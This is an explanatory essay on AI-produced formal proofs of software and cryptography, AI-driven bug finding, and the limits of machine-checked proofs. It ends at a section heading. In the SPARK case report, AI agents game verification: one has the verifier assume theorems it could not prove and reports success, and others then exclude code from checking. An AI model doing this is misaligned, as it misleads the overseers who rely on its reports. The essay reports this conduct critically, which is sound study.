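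An AI agent first wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. The system also needed a formal description of what each instruction in AArch64, the instruction set of most phones, does to the processor's registers and memory. A team of prover agents then worked without supervision, and the system accepted only proofs of the approved specification that had passed Lean's kernel. The whole process took four weeks, according to a German article also titled *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026). DeepMind says comparable work used to take expert teams years.

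The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), DeepMind's announcement, gives the vaguer figure of over three million. The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which people do have to check. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those in 260 hours, or six or seven working weeks. Reading all the proofs at the same speed would take more than 30 years.

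The researchers proved security in two ways. A *symbolic* proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and shows that the protocol never reveals the key. A *computational* proof lets the attacker run any practical algorithm on the actual bits, and shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. If somebody solved that problem, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer show that the protocol is secure.

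DeepMind also tested whether the system could recognise real flaws by putting two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed back into an isolated copy of the code. Schock reports that both times the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is more informative than a failure to prove the code secure would have been. But two bugs is a small sample, and the model's training data may have included public descriptions of them.

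EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that DeepMind verified only a small test program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messaging, and left out the rest of the library. The proofs therefore don't show that all of Signal is secure. They also don't protect someone whose phone has malware that takes screenshots, since that malware doesn't need to break the encryption.

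### Ordinary PCs

DeepMind chose AArch64, so the proofs apply to the processors in people's phones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), by Malte Leip of the security firm Zellic, describes a first step for PCs and servers. Zellic and its partner V12 started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a Lean proof about the complete run of a small Linux program on an x86 processor. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

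x86 programs are much harder to reason about than the RISC-V ones in Anthropic's project. Before a plain C program even begins its own work, glibc on x86 typically goes through about ten times as many distinct instructions. Leip gives the example of a routine that compares two pieces of text. The simple library that Anthropic used does this in 14 instructions with 4 jumps on RISC-V, while the fast version that glibc picked for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

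The theorem assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash while glibc starts up. Zellic has also verified far less software than Anthropic. The result mainly shows that moving from a convenient processor to a common one is difficult but possible, even for a small company with access to frontier models.

### How much of the world's software this covers

Nobody seems to have measured what share of deployed software has any kind of proof, but it must be tiny. Anthropic's 123 libraries are roughly an eighth of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, and the theorems cover only parts of those libraries. Chrome alone has about 50 million lines of code.

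Verified code looks more widespread when measured by the number of devices that run it. The technology writer Reinhardt reports that Apple has published proofs for its versions of two encryption algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, in a library that runs on 2.5 billion devices. Verified code is still a very small part of the software on an iPhone. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the company's ongoing work to verify parts of SymCrypt, its encryption library. Encryption is a natural place for companies to start because the code is short, mistakes are very damaging, and public standards already define what the code should compute. It isn't clear how much of Apple's and Microsoft's verification work AI did.

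Verified replacements for existing software have a poor record. The essay on cyber resilience describes miTLS, a verified program for encrypting web traffic that researchers developed over ten years. Few people used it, partly because applications written for OpenSSL, the popular alternative, would have needed rewriting. CompCert can produce slower programs than other compilers because it lacks some of their more aggressive optimisations, which nobody has verified. Even coding style caused difficulties when Firefox adopted a verified encryption library.

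The 2026 projects avoid much of this trouble by proving properties of software that people already run. Signal's developers don't have to switch libraries, or even change the one they have. That may matter as much as the lower cost of the proofs.

Besides improving security, verification can help developers speed up their code safely. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca mentions a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers, where Harmonic's Aristotle fixed bugs and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Engineers are often nervous about replacing working code with faster, more complicated code, so some who wouldn't pay for a security proof might well pay for a proof of equivalence.

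### When the code changes

A theorem about compiled code applies to one exact sequence of instructions. Adding a feature changes that sequence, and a new compiler version can change it even if the source stays the same. Somebody must then repair the proof before it applies to the new program.

Before Lean, Leonardo de Moura built the logic solver Z3, which Microsoft used to catch thousands of defects. But early attempts to verify whole programs failed because small edits to the code broke the proofs, according to a 2026 slide presentation by Lean.

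Automatic provers might make more difference to keeping software verified than to verifying it in the first place. If a project accepts ten changes a day and one in 20 breaks the proof, the proof needs repair every other day. A specialist who needs a week for each repair would fall further and further behind, while an agent that needs an hour would keep up.

Some informal evidence suggests that the human effort is falling. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof, about a model of a blockchain network, that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The network's developers would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of it, which would leave a person with about a day's work. This is a guess, but it should be easy for the developers to check because the proof is already finished.

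Keeping proofs up to date also costs money. Everyone who uses an open-source library benefits from a proof about it, but the library's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, would bear most of the cost. Unless a company or government pays for agents to redo the proofs after each release, the 180 million lines will increasingly describe old versions of the software.

An organisation that insists on running only verified versions must also wait for a proof before it can install an urgent fix for a flaw that the specification didn't cover. Attackers can study the fix as soon as developers publish it.

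De Moura's own project, Signal Shot, aims to translate libsignal's Rust source code into Lean and prove properties of the translation. These proofs would be less sensitive to changes of compiler and would still hold on a different processor. However, users would have to trust the translation and the compiler, which DeepMind's approach doesn't require.

### What to verify first

With most software out of reach, the essay on cyber resilience recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only where there is a definite plan for people to adopt the result. Its formula gives these costs for the candidates it names, with seL4's 20 person-years for 10,000 lines as the reference:

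| Program | What it does | Lines of code | Person-years without AI | With a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Isolates customers' programs in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 55,000 | 605 | 61 |
| libcurl | Transfers data over the internet | 149,000 | 4,440 | 444 |
| KVM | Runs virtual machines in Linux | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
| SQLite | Stores data on phones and other devices | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 |

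These figures now look too high, at least for proofs of a single property. Claude's proof about its Lean version of zlib took far less than 61 person-years of human work. The essay predicted that, without a major effort, AI would speed up verification 3 to 10 times over the next few years. If DeepMind's four weeks replaced even two years of a team's time, the speedup was 26-fold. But comparing calendar time ignores the size of the teams and the cost of running the agents.

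Splitting a program up would also reduce the effort of proving it correct. If effort grows with the square of length, ten equal pieces together take a tenth of the effort of the whole, since 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10. The reduction is smaller in practice because somebody must also prove that the pieces work together.

Galois puts memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries first. Each separates something valuable from potentially hostile code or people, so a proof about a small amount of code can limit the damage from bugs elsewhere. Galois has an interest in the answer because it sells formal verification, but the reasoning is sound.

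RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, has funded a test on a similar target. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux that sets up a widely used kind of encrypted connection. Galois will use Rocq, and the company Math, Inc. will attempt the same task in Lean. If they fail, they will publish a detailed account of what stopped them, which would be especially useful because companies in this field mostly announce successes.

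Proofs should be compared with alternatives such as rewriting C programs in Rust, which would prevent most memory-safety bugs. These bugs make up about 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to the essay on cyber resilience. Proving that a C library cannot crash is therefore most useful where a rewrite is impractical, as it often is for old code with many users. libsignal is already written in Rust, so DeepMind's proofs about keys and secrecy address problems that Rust doesn't prevent.

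### Have the proofs prevented any attacks?

There seems to be no evidence yet that an AI-written proof has stopped an attack. The large projects are only weeks old, and Anthropic's theorems describe a kind of computer that few of the libraries' users have. Finding and patching bugs that had survived for years is valuable, but most bugs are never exploited, so the number of bugs fixed is a poor guide to the number of attacks prevented.

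Attackers can also use flaws that never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses *logic bugs*, where a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should behave but rarely fails in a way that automatic tools notice. For example, suppose a JSON message gives someone's role twice, first as "user" and then as "admin". cJSON looks up the first value, while JavaScript's built-in reader keeps the last. If one program checks permissions with cJSON and another acts on the message in JavaScript, an ordinary user may get an administrator's powers. This could happen even if both programs had been proved never to crash.

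Researchers could start to measure the effect by recording new vulnerabilities in the verified functions over several years and comparing them with those in similar unverified functions. Even a large drop wouldn't prove that there were fewer successful attacks, because attackers might move to the unverified parts of the same systems.

How much that matters depends on how good the attackers are. Suppose a hospital's computers have ten exploitable flaws, and proofs remove eight of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw in a year, independently of the others, the proofs cut the chance of finding at least one from 65% to 19%. If AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 90%, the proofs cut the chance of finding at least one only from nearly 100% to 99%.

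## Evidence from attacks: how far proving ability helps attackers

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from the ability to prove theorems. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, argued in 2024 that a prover would help attackers by narrowing their search. An attacker who can prove that a whole set of attacks must fail can discard the set without trying any of them. A defender can use the same method but has more to search, because they need a design that withstands every attack and may have to reject many designs before finding one. However, the defender can reuse any component that has been proved secure.

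### The two searches in numbers

Suppose a system has 1,000 entry points, an attacker can think of 1,000 things to try at each, and only one of the million possible attacks works. An attacker who tries them in random order needs about 500,000 tests on average to find it.

Now suppose the attacker has a prover, and each attempt to prove an entry point safe takes as much effort as 50 tests. The prover succeeds at 990 entry points but fails at the flawed one and at nine others that are safe but complicated. The attacker goes through the entry points in random order and runs the 1,000 tests only where the proof fails. On average this takes 500 proof attempts, which take the effort of 25,000 tests, plus about 5,000 actual tests. The total, equivalent to 30,000 tests, is about a seventeenth of the original effort.

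In this example, an attacker would be better off without the prover if each proof attempt took more effort than 990 tests. When a line of verified code took half a day of expert work, no attacker would have bothered with proofs, so making them easier helps attackers as well as defenders. But experience can save even more effort than the prover does. An attacker who correctly guesses that the flaw is in one of 20 entry points needs only about 10,000 tests and no proofs.

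The defender's system has five components with 200 entry points each. Each component has ten possible designs, only one of which is secure. A defender who can prove components secure separately has only 50 designs to check, rather than all 100,000 combinations. Each design takes up to 200 proofs, which are as much work as 10,000 tests. The whole search therefore takes the work of at most 500,000 tests, far more than the attacker's 30,000. If 100 products then use the same five components, this comes to only 5,000 tests per product.

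Real components don't combine so neatly, so somebody also has to prove that they work together. For example, two programs that never crash can still let an ordinary user act as an administrator if they read the same JSON message differently. Attackers benefit from reuse too, since a flaw in a shared component works against all 100 products. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues) studies a logic for proving that a program contains a bug by reasoning about its parts. This logic mirrors the older Hoare logic, which is used to prove that a program doesn't contain a bug. Attackers, like defenders, can therefore build large proofs out of small ones.

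Defenders can also avoid most of the search for a design by starting with existing software. Anthropic's verified libraries needed at most a few repairs before the proofs succeeded, which is much less work than choosing among 50 designs.

### Do attackers need proofs?

The two sides are trying to establish different kinds of statement:

```
defender:  for every input d, the program is safe on d
attacker:  for some input d, the program is not safe on d
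```

The attacker needs only one example, and can check it by running the program. Nothing about this requires a proof assistant.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of AI finding such examples. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks.

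Anthropic's account of the project doesn't mention theorem proving. Anthropic or an outside security firm confirmed each finding by reproducing the problem. Of 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as rated. A proof checker that was wrong one time in ten would be worthless, but an attacker can tolerate that error rate by dropping attacks that don't work.

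The totals deserve some caution. In November, Anthropic lowered its published count of bugs reported to open-source maintainers, mainly because many were duplicates of its other findings. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack, which can require long and careful reasoning about what a program will do.

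The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubts that Mythos was unique. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he notes that the AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, to be comparable, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Aisle's result is weaker than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find after somebody has announced it. Still, if smaller models can do much of this work, it probably doesn't depend on exceptional skill at proving theorems.

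In December 2026, Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The simplest methods worked best, even though logic bugs look like a better opportunity for formal methods, since somebody has to work out the unwritten rule before any tool can detect that a program breaks it. The comparison comes from one laboratory and covers one class of bug, but it suggests that an attacker would do well to start by asking a good model to look for the bug, and build something more elaborate only if that fails.

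Other experiments have found that formal descriptions help. In *Specula* (2026), a language model describes how a program such as the database MongoDB works in a formal language called TLA+. A *model checker* then explores the sequences of events that the description allows and looks for one that breaks a rule. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the system found 62 bugs for about $16 each. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found only 10, at about $59 each, and raised 39 false alarms that got as far as an attempt to reproduce the bug. Specula ruled out 33 of these only by running the real program and failing to reproduce the bug.

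Rashid and Malik (2026), in *LLM2Alloy*, had a model turn a software library's documentation into a formal specification and then derive tests from it. The tests showed that the library accepted duplicate names, which its documentation ruled out. When the model wrote tests directly from the same documentation, it missed the bug in all three attempts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalise part of Anthropic's own software, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but they argue convincingly that formalising a program forces people and models to spell out assumptions they would otherwise skip.

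Attackers could use all of these methods on open-source code. Private software would be harder, because only the developers have the source and know what the program is supposed to do. Many of the bugs would also be useless to attackers, since a library that accepts two identical names is faulty but not necessarily insecure. Much of the benefit seems to come from describing the program precisely, which is quite different from Omohundro's idea of proving large sets of attacks impossible. There is no public account of an attacker using such proofs to narrow a search, although attackers seldom publish their methods.

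### When the mathematics is the target

Proving ability matters much more in cryptography, because most of the ciphers that let strangers communicate privately depend on a mathematical problem being hard. In a toy version of one common method, Alice picks a secret number, 6, and computes 5⁶ = 15,625. She divides this by 23 and sends only the remainder, 8. An eavesdropper who wants her secret has to find the power of 5 that leaves a remainder of 8, which takes six tries. If Alice replaces 23 with a suitable number hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can find her secret in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web, uses a similar idea with a different kind of multiplication and shorter numbers.

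Suppose Alice has a complete formal proof that her program computes the 8 correctly, never crashes, and doesn't reveal the 6 through a bug or its running time. If somebody discovers a quick way to get from 8 to 6, they can still read her messages. The program still meets its specification, because it is supposed to send the 8.

DeepMind's proofs about Signal have the same gap, since they depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve. Nobody can currently prove that they are, and a proof would also settle the question of P versus NP, which is still open. Cryptographers instead assume a problem is hard when many capable people have failed to solve it. Those failures were good evidence when only humans could attempt the problems, but they are weaker evidence about what a new AI system will find.

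In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The model completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The second improves an existing attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The reduced version scrambles the data seven times instead of at least ten. Neither attack affects any system in use. NIST, the US standards agency, was still evaluating HAWK, so the first attack helped defenders by exposing a weak design before anybody depended on it.

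The two results also differ in how much a proof helps in checking them. Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and watch it recover the key. The AES result is a subtler speedup and much harder to check. A Lean proof can help, but Green warns that experts must still confirm that the theorem describes the attack correctly.

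### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a quick way to do it in hundreds. Two new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of such problems. Cryptographers call these standards *post-quantum* because they expect them to withstand quantum computers, which could in principle break older methods.

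One paper describes an attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra structure. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, which means it grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial formula, n to the power of log₂ n, gives 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for the exponential 2ⁿ and 2³⁰ for the polynomial n³. The attack would also need a large, reliable quantum computer, which nobody has built.

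In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST said a few days later that it remained confident in its standards.

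Lean had checked the proofs, which was useful because nobody owns the machine needed to test the attack. Defenders probably benefited most, because a standards agency has to decide today which problems people should trust for decades, while a criminal has little use for certainty about an attack that nobody can run. The results in the three supportive papers also required proof, since no number of failed attacks would establish them.

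### The discoveries of December 2026

A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods.

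They haven't named the algorithms either. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the public clues. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA, another older method, or elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the widely used version, which is consistent with Valsorda's guess but doesn't confirm it.

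A weakness can matter a great deal without being a complete break. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 10 trillion years to finish it. If a shortcut reduced the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. These figures are illustrative, because the companies haven't disclosed the size of any improvement.

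Outsiders also can't tell whether formal proof played any part in the discoveries. But the discoveries do suggest that mathematical ability in general models can undermine security in ways that verifying code can't fix. Alex Ray had hoped that better provers would help verify cryptographic algorithms, and they can, but the same ability can also break an algorithm that is implemented perfectly.

It is harder to say that the research made the world less safe. The weaknesses already existed, and two laboratories each found something within months, so others probably could too. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in that conclusion because they are building the models. But any risk from publicly finding these weaknesses should be compared with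 the risk of a hostile government finding them first and telling nobody.

### Attacks arrive faster than repairs

An attacker can use a new flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write and test a patch, and persuade people to install it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. That share is low partly because the count was taken early, as maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much quicker, and used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

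Even a very rich company can fall behind on fixing bugs. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April alone. A Microsoft manager told a meeting in May that engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap between bugs found and bugs fixed.

The PHP emergency of October 2026 went better than many people expected. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and found two critical flaws. The project released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word leaked early, and how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites while they waited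 for the fixes. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of mass exploitation. Defenders had a head start because the people who found the flaws reported them. If criminals had run the same audit, defenders would have first learned of the flaws from the attacks.

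Replacing a cipher takes longer than patching a program because both ends of every connection have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch to post-quantum standards up from several years away to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a clinic sends records in 2026 that must stay private for 20 years, and adopts a new cipher in mid-2027. Any records an eavesdropper copied in 2026 are protected only by the old cipher, which must remain unbroken until 2046. Signatures are easier to secure after the fact because a forgery works only while somebody still accepts the old scheme.

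Officials have tried to convey urgency without causing panic. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that a government statement accompanying the NSA's warning denied any "immediate and widespread threat". This is reassuring about the next few weeks, but it doesn't help people whose old messages are already in a foreign archive.

### Could defenders win in the long run?

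Schneier expects a more dangerous few years, followed by an advantage for defenders. Developers can run the best bug-finding tools before they release a program, and attackers usually have to wait until afterwards. Once developers fix a flaw, no attacker can use it against the new version. A given program also contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders who keep finding and fixing them should eventually remove them all.

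This works only if developers fix flaws faster than they add new ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its developers fix 20 a week, and their other changes introduce 5 a week. The backlog takes 67 weeks to clear, or 29 if they fix 40 a week. If they fix 20 and introduce 20, it never clears, however good their bug-finding tools are. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) wrote in April that AI-written programs were generally full of vulnerabilities and that he didn't know how much better they would get.

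Proving properties of new code before release keeps out whole classes of flaw. Schneier notes that large organisations delay updates for fear of breaking their systems, so a proof that a patch changes only the faulty behaviour could also get it installed sooner. I expect these uses to matter more than finding bugs, which AI already does faster than people can repair them.

Many devices will never get a patch. Cheap cameras, old industrial controllers and other equipment often have no security team, and some of it can't accept updates. Proofs and bug reports don't protect such a device unless its owner replaces it or blocks attacks before they reach it. Attackers who run out of software flaws can also use stolen passwords or deceive people with convincing fake voices, and verifying a program doesn't keep out an attacker who has the right password.

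Defenders also need access to strong models at least as early as attackers do. Anthropic tried to arrange this with Mythos. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). This head start is probably short, because a comparable model was already on sale while Anthropic was restricting Mythos. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

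Defenders benefit from sharing for a similar reason. An attacker who finds one flaw can use it against every organisation that runs the same software. If each defender searches alone, they all repeat the same work, whereas with a shared patch or a public proof the group only has to do it once. Omohundro makes this point about reusable components.

The long-run case is weaker for cryptography, because defenders can't exhaust mathematical ideas the way they can exhaust the flaws in a program. They can, however, make ciphers easy to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this agility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. The 2026 discoveries came at a fairly lucky time, since NIST had already published replacements.

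Designers can also combine two ciphers based on different problems, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Signal's handshake does this to keep messages secret, using an elliptic curve alongside a post-quantum method. If each problem had an independent 10% chance of being solved within 20 years, the chance of both being solved would be 1%. But an AI that gets much better at mathematics in general could make progress on both, so the true figure may be well above 1%.

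## Case reports: what a checked proof leaves unproved

A proof about software depends on other assumptions besides the hardness of mathematical problems, and parts of the trusted base failed in 2026 too. People documented faults in specifications, in models of the machine and even in Lean's kernel. Mathematicians also found Lean files that don't prove what the accompanying paper claims.

### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

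*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language with its own verifier. A person supervised but wrote no code or proofs. The verifier proved 49,280 small theorems about the code. One module, for a post-quantum method called FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable job.

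That module had a bug. FrodoKEM hides a message in a grid of 64 numbers, and the agent's program always stored two bits in each number. This is right for the smallest version, whose message is 128 bits long, but the largest version's 256-bit message doesn't fit. The smallest version passed all its tests, and only the official test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Another agent-written program implemented SSH, which people use to log in to distant computers. The agent swapped two ingredients in the formula for the encryption keys:

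```
standard:  key = HASH(K, H, X, session)
agent:     key = HASH(K, X, H, session)
```

K is the secret that the two computers share, H is a digest of their opening exchange, and X is a letter that marks which key they are computing. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, succeeded because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted packet came out wrong. Two copies of the agent's program would have computed the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's packets, so testing the program against itself would have missed the bug.

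The theorems for both modules covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside the program's memory. A fuller specification could have ruled out both bugs, but the agents also wrote the specifications and could have made the same mistakes in them. Philipp concludes that people must compare the specification with the published standard. Even that may not be enough, because *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes a set of verified checkers that AI agents built, reports that reviewers also found defects in the published standards.

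Agents also sometimes get a proof accepted by weakening what they have to prove. In one of Philipp's early projects, an agent couldn't prove some theorems, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents excluded whole sections of code from verification instead. A blanket ban on exclusions wouldn't work, because SPARK can't model some necessary code, such as the networking code.

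### What the machine model leaves out

Here is a simplified function that compares a guess with a 16-byte secret:

```
for i from 0 to 15:
    if guess[i] ≠ secret[i]: return "wrong"
return "right"
```

A prover could easily confirm that a function comparing a guess with a 16-byte secret returns "right" exactly when the two match. But if the function stops at the first wrong byte, a guess takes slightly longer when its first byte is correct. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the second. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸, for someone who can't measure the time.

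The usual models of a program describe its results but not how long it takes to run. Philipp therefore ran two timing tests on much of the encryption code and had the agents fix whatever failed. But tests can miss a timing leak, and Philipp lists timing among the remaining risks. Another remaining risk is the compiler, which nobody has verified. The proofs by Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoid the compiler risk by describing the compiled code.

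Proofs about compiled code still assume that the hardware works as described. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. Attackers can use this to extract encryption keys. A proof that one program can't alter another's memory normally assumes that stored values stay put, so the attack can work even if the proof is valid.

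Software that a verified program depends on can fail in the same way. A researcher looked for bugs in a program with Lean proofs and found two. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which compiled Lean programs rely.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI help, that Lean's official kernel accepted.

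*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the cause of the bug. Lean users can define new types of data, and a type can have parameters, as "list of numbers" does. A *phantom* parameter appears in a type's name but not in its contents. When one type occurred inside the definition of another, the kernel built an auxiliary type without the phantom parameters, so it never checked them. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows in Lean's logic.

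Nobody could have triggered the bug by accident in an ordinary proof, because the part of Lean that reads users' files checks the parameters first. To bypass that check, the file had to contain a small program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

Nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted the disproof. It handled phantom parameters correctly but had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof exploited both bugs, and nanoda accepted it only because the copy used was outdated. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

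Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and compares such checkers to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that then breaks down too. The Collatz case is weak support for this, because an up-to-date nanoda should have rejected the file. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, is harsher and blames the Collatz case on blind spots that the two checkers share, but de Moura attributes it to two unrelated bugs. A later bug fits the criticism better, since according to Lean's release notes, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel, though the developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, would not have.

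If two checkers each miss one random mistake in 1,000, independently of each other, both will miss about one in a million. This doesn't hold against an adversary, who can keep searching until they find an invalid proof that both accept. Lean's manual therefore distinguishes honest proofs from "malicious" ones. Lean puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the second group and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them. A proof exploiting the Collatz bug could get past comparator too, as Lean (2026) acknowledged when releasing the fix.

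Some faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the blue marks that Lean's editor displays beside a checked theorem. The proof exploited a fault in a function that cuts up text. Lean's manual recommends relying on those marks only in everyday work with honest proofs.

### Repairing the kernel

Hales begins his discussion of Lean's reliability with the logic, citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner about the family of logics that includes Lean's. Standard set theory translates into this kind of logic, and a version of the logic translates back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore mean a contradiction in that extended set theory, which would astonish most mathematicians. De Moura likewise describes the Collatz bug as a programming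 mistake that leaves Lean's theory intact.

The longer repair, a new kernel called Con-leche, is meant to guard against programming mistakes. Claude proved it consistent, and it comes with a theorem that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. This still requires trusting that the set theory is consistent and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof correctly. But a bug in Lean's kernel could have invalidated the result only by letting through a false theorem about kernels, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

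Con-leche could still go wrong if Lean's compiler or runtime has a bug. So Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's and Rust's compilers have the same bug. A single command now rechecks a project in a sandbox using all the kernels. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

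### When the Lean file and the paper disagree

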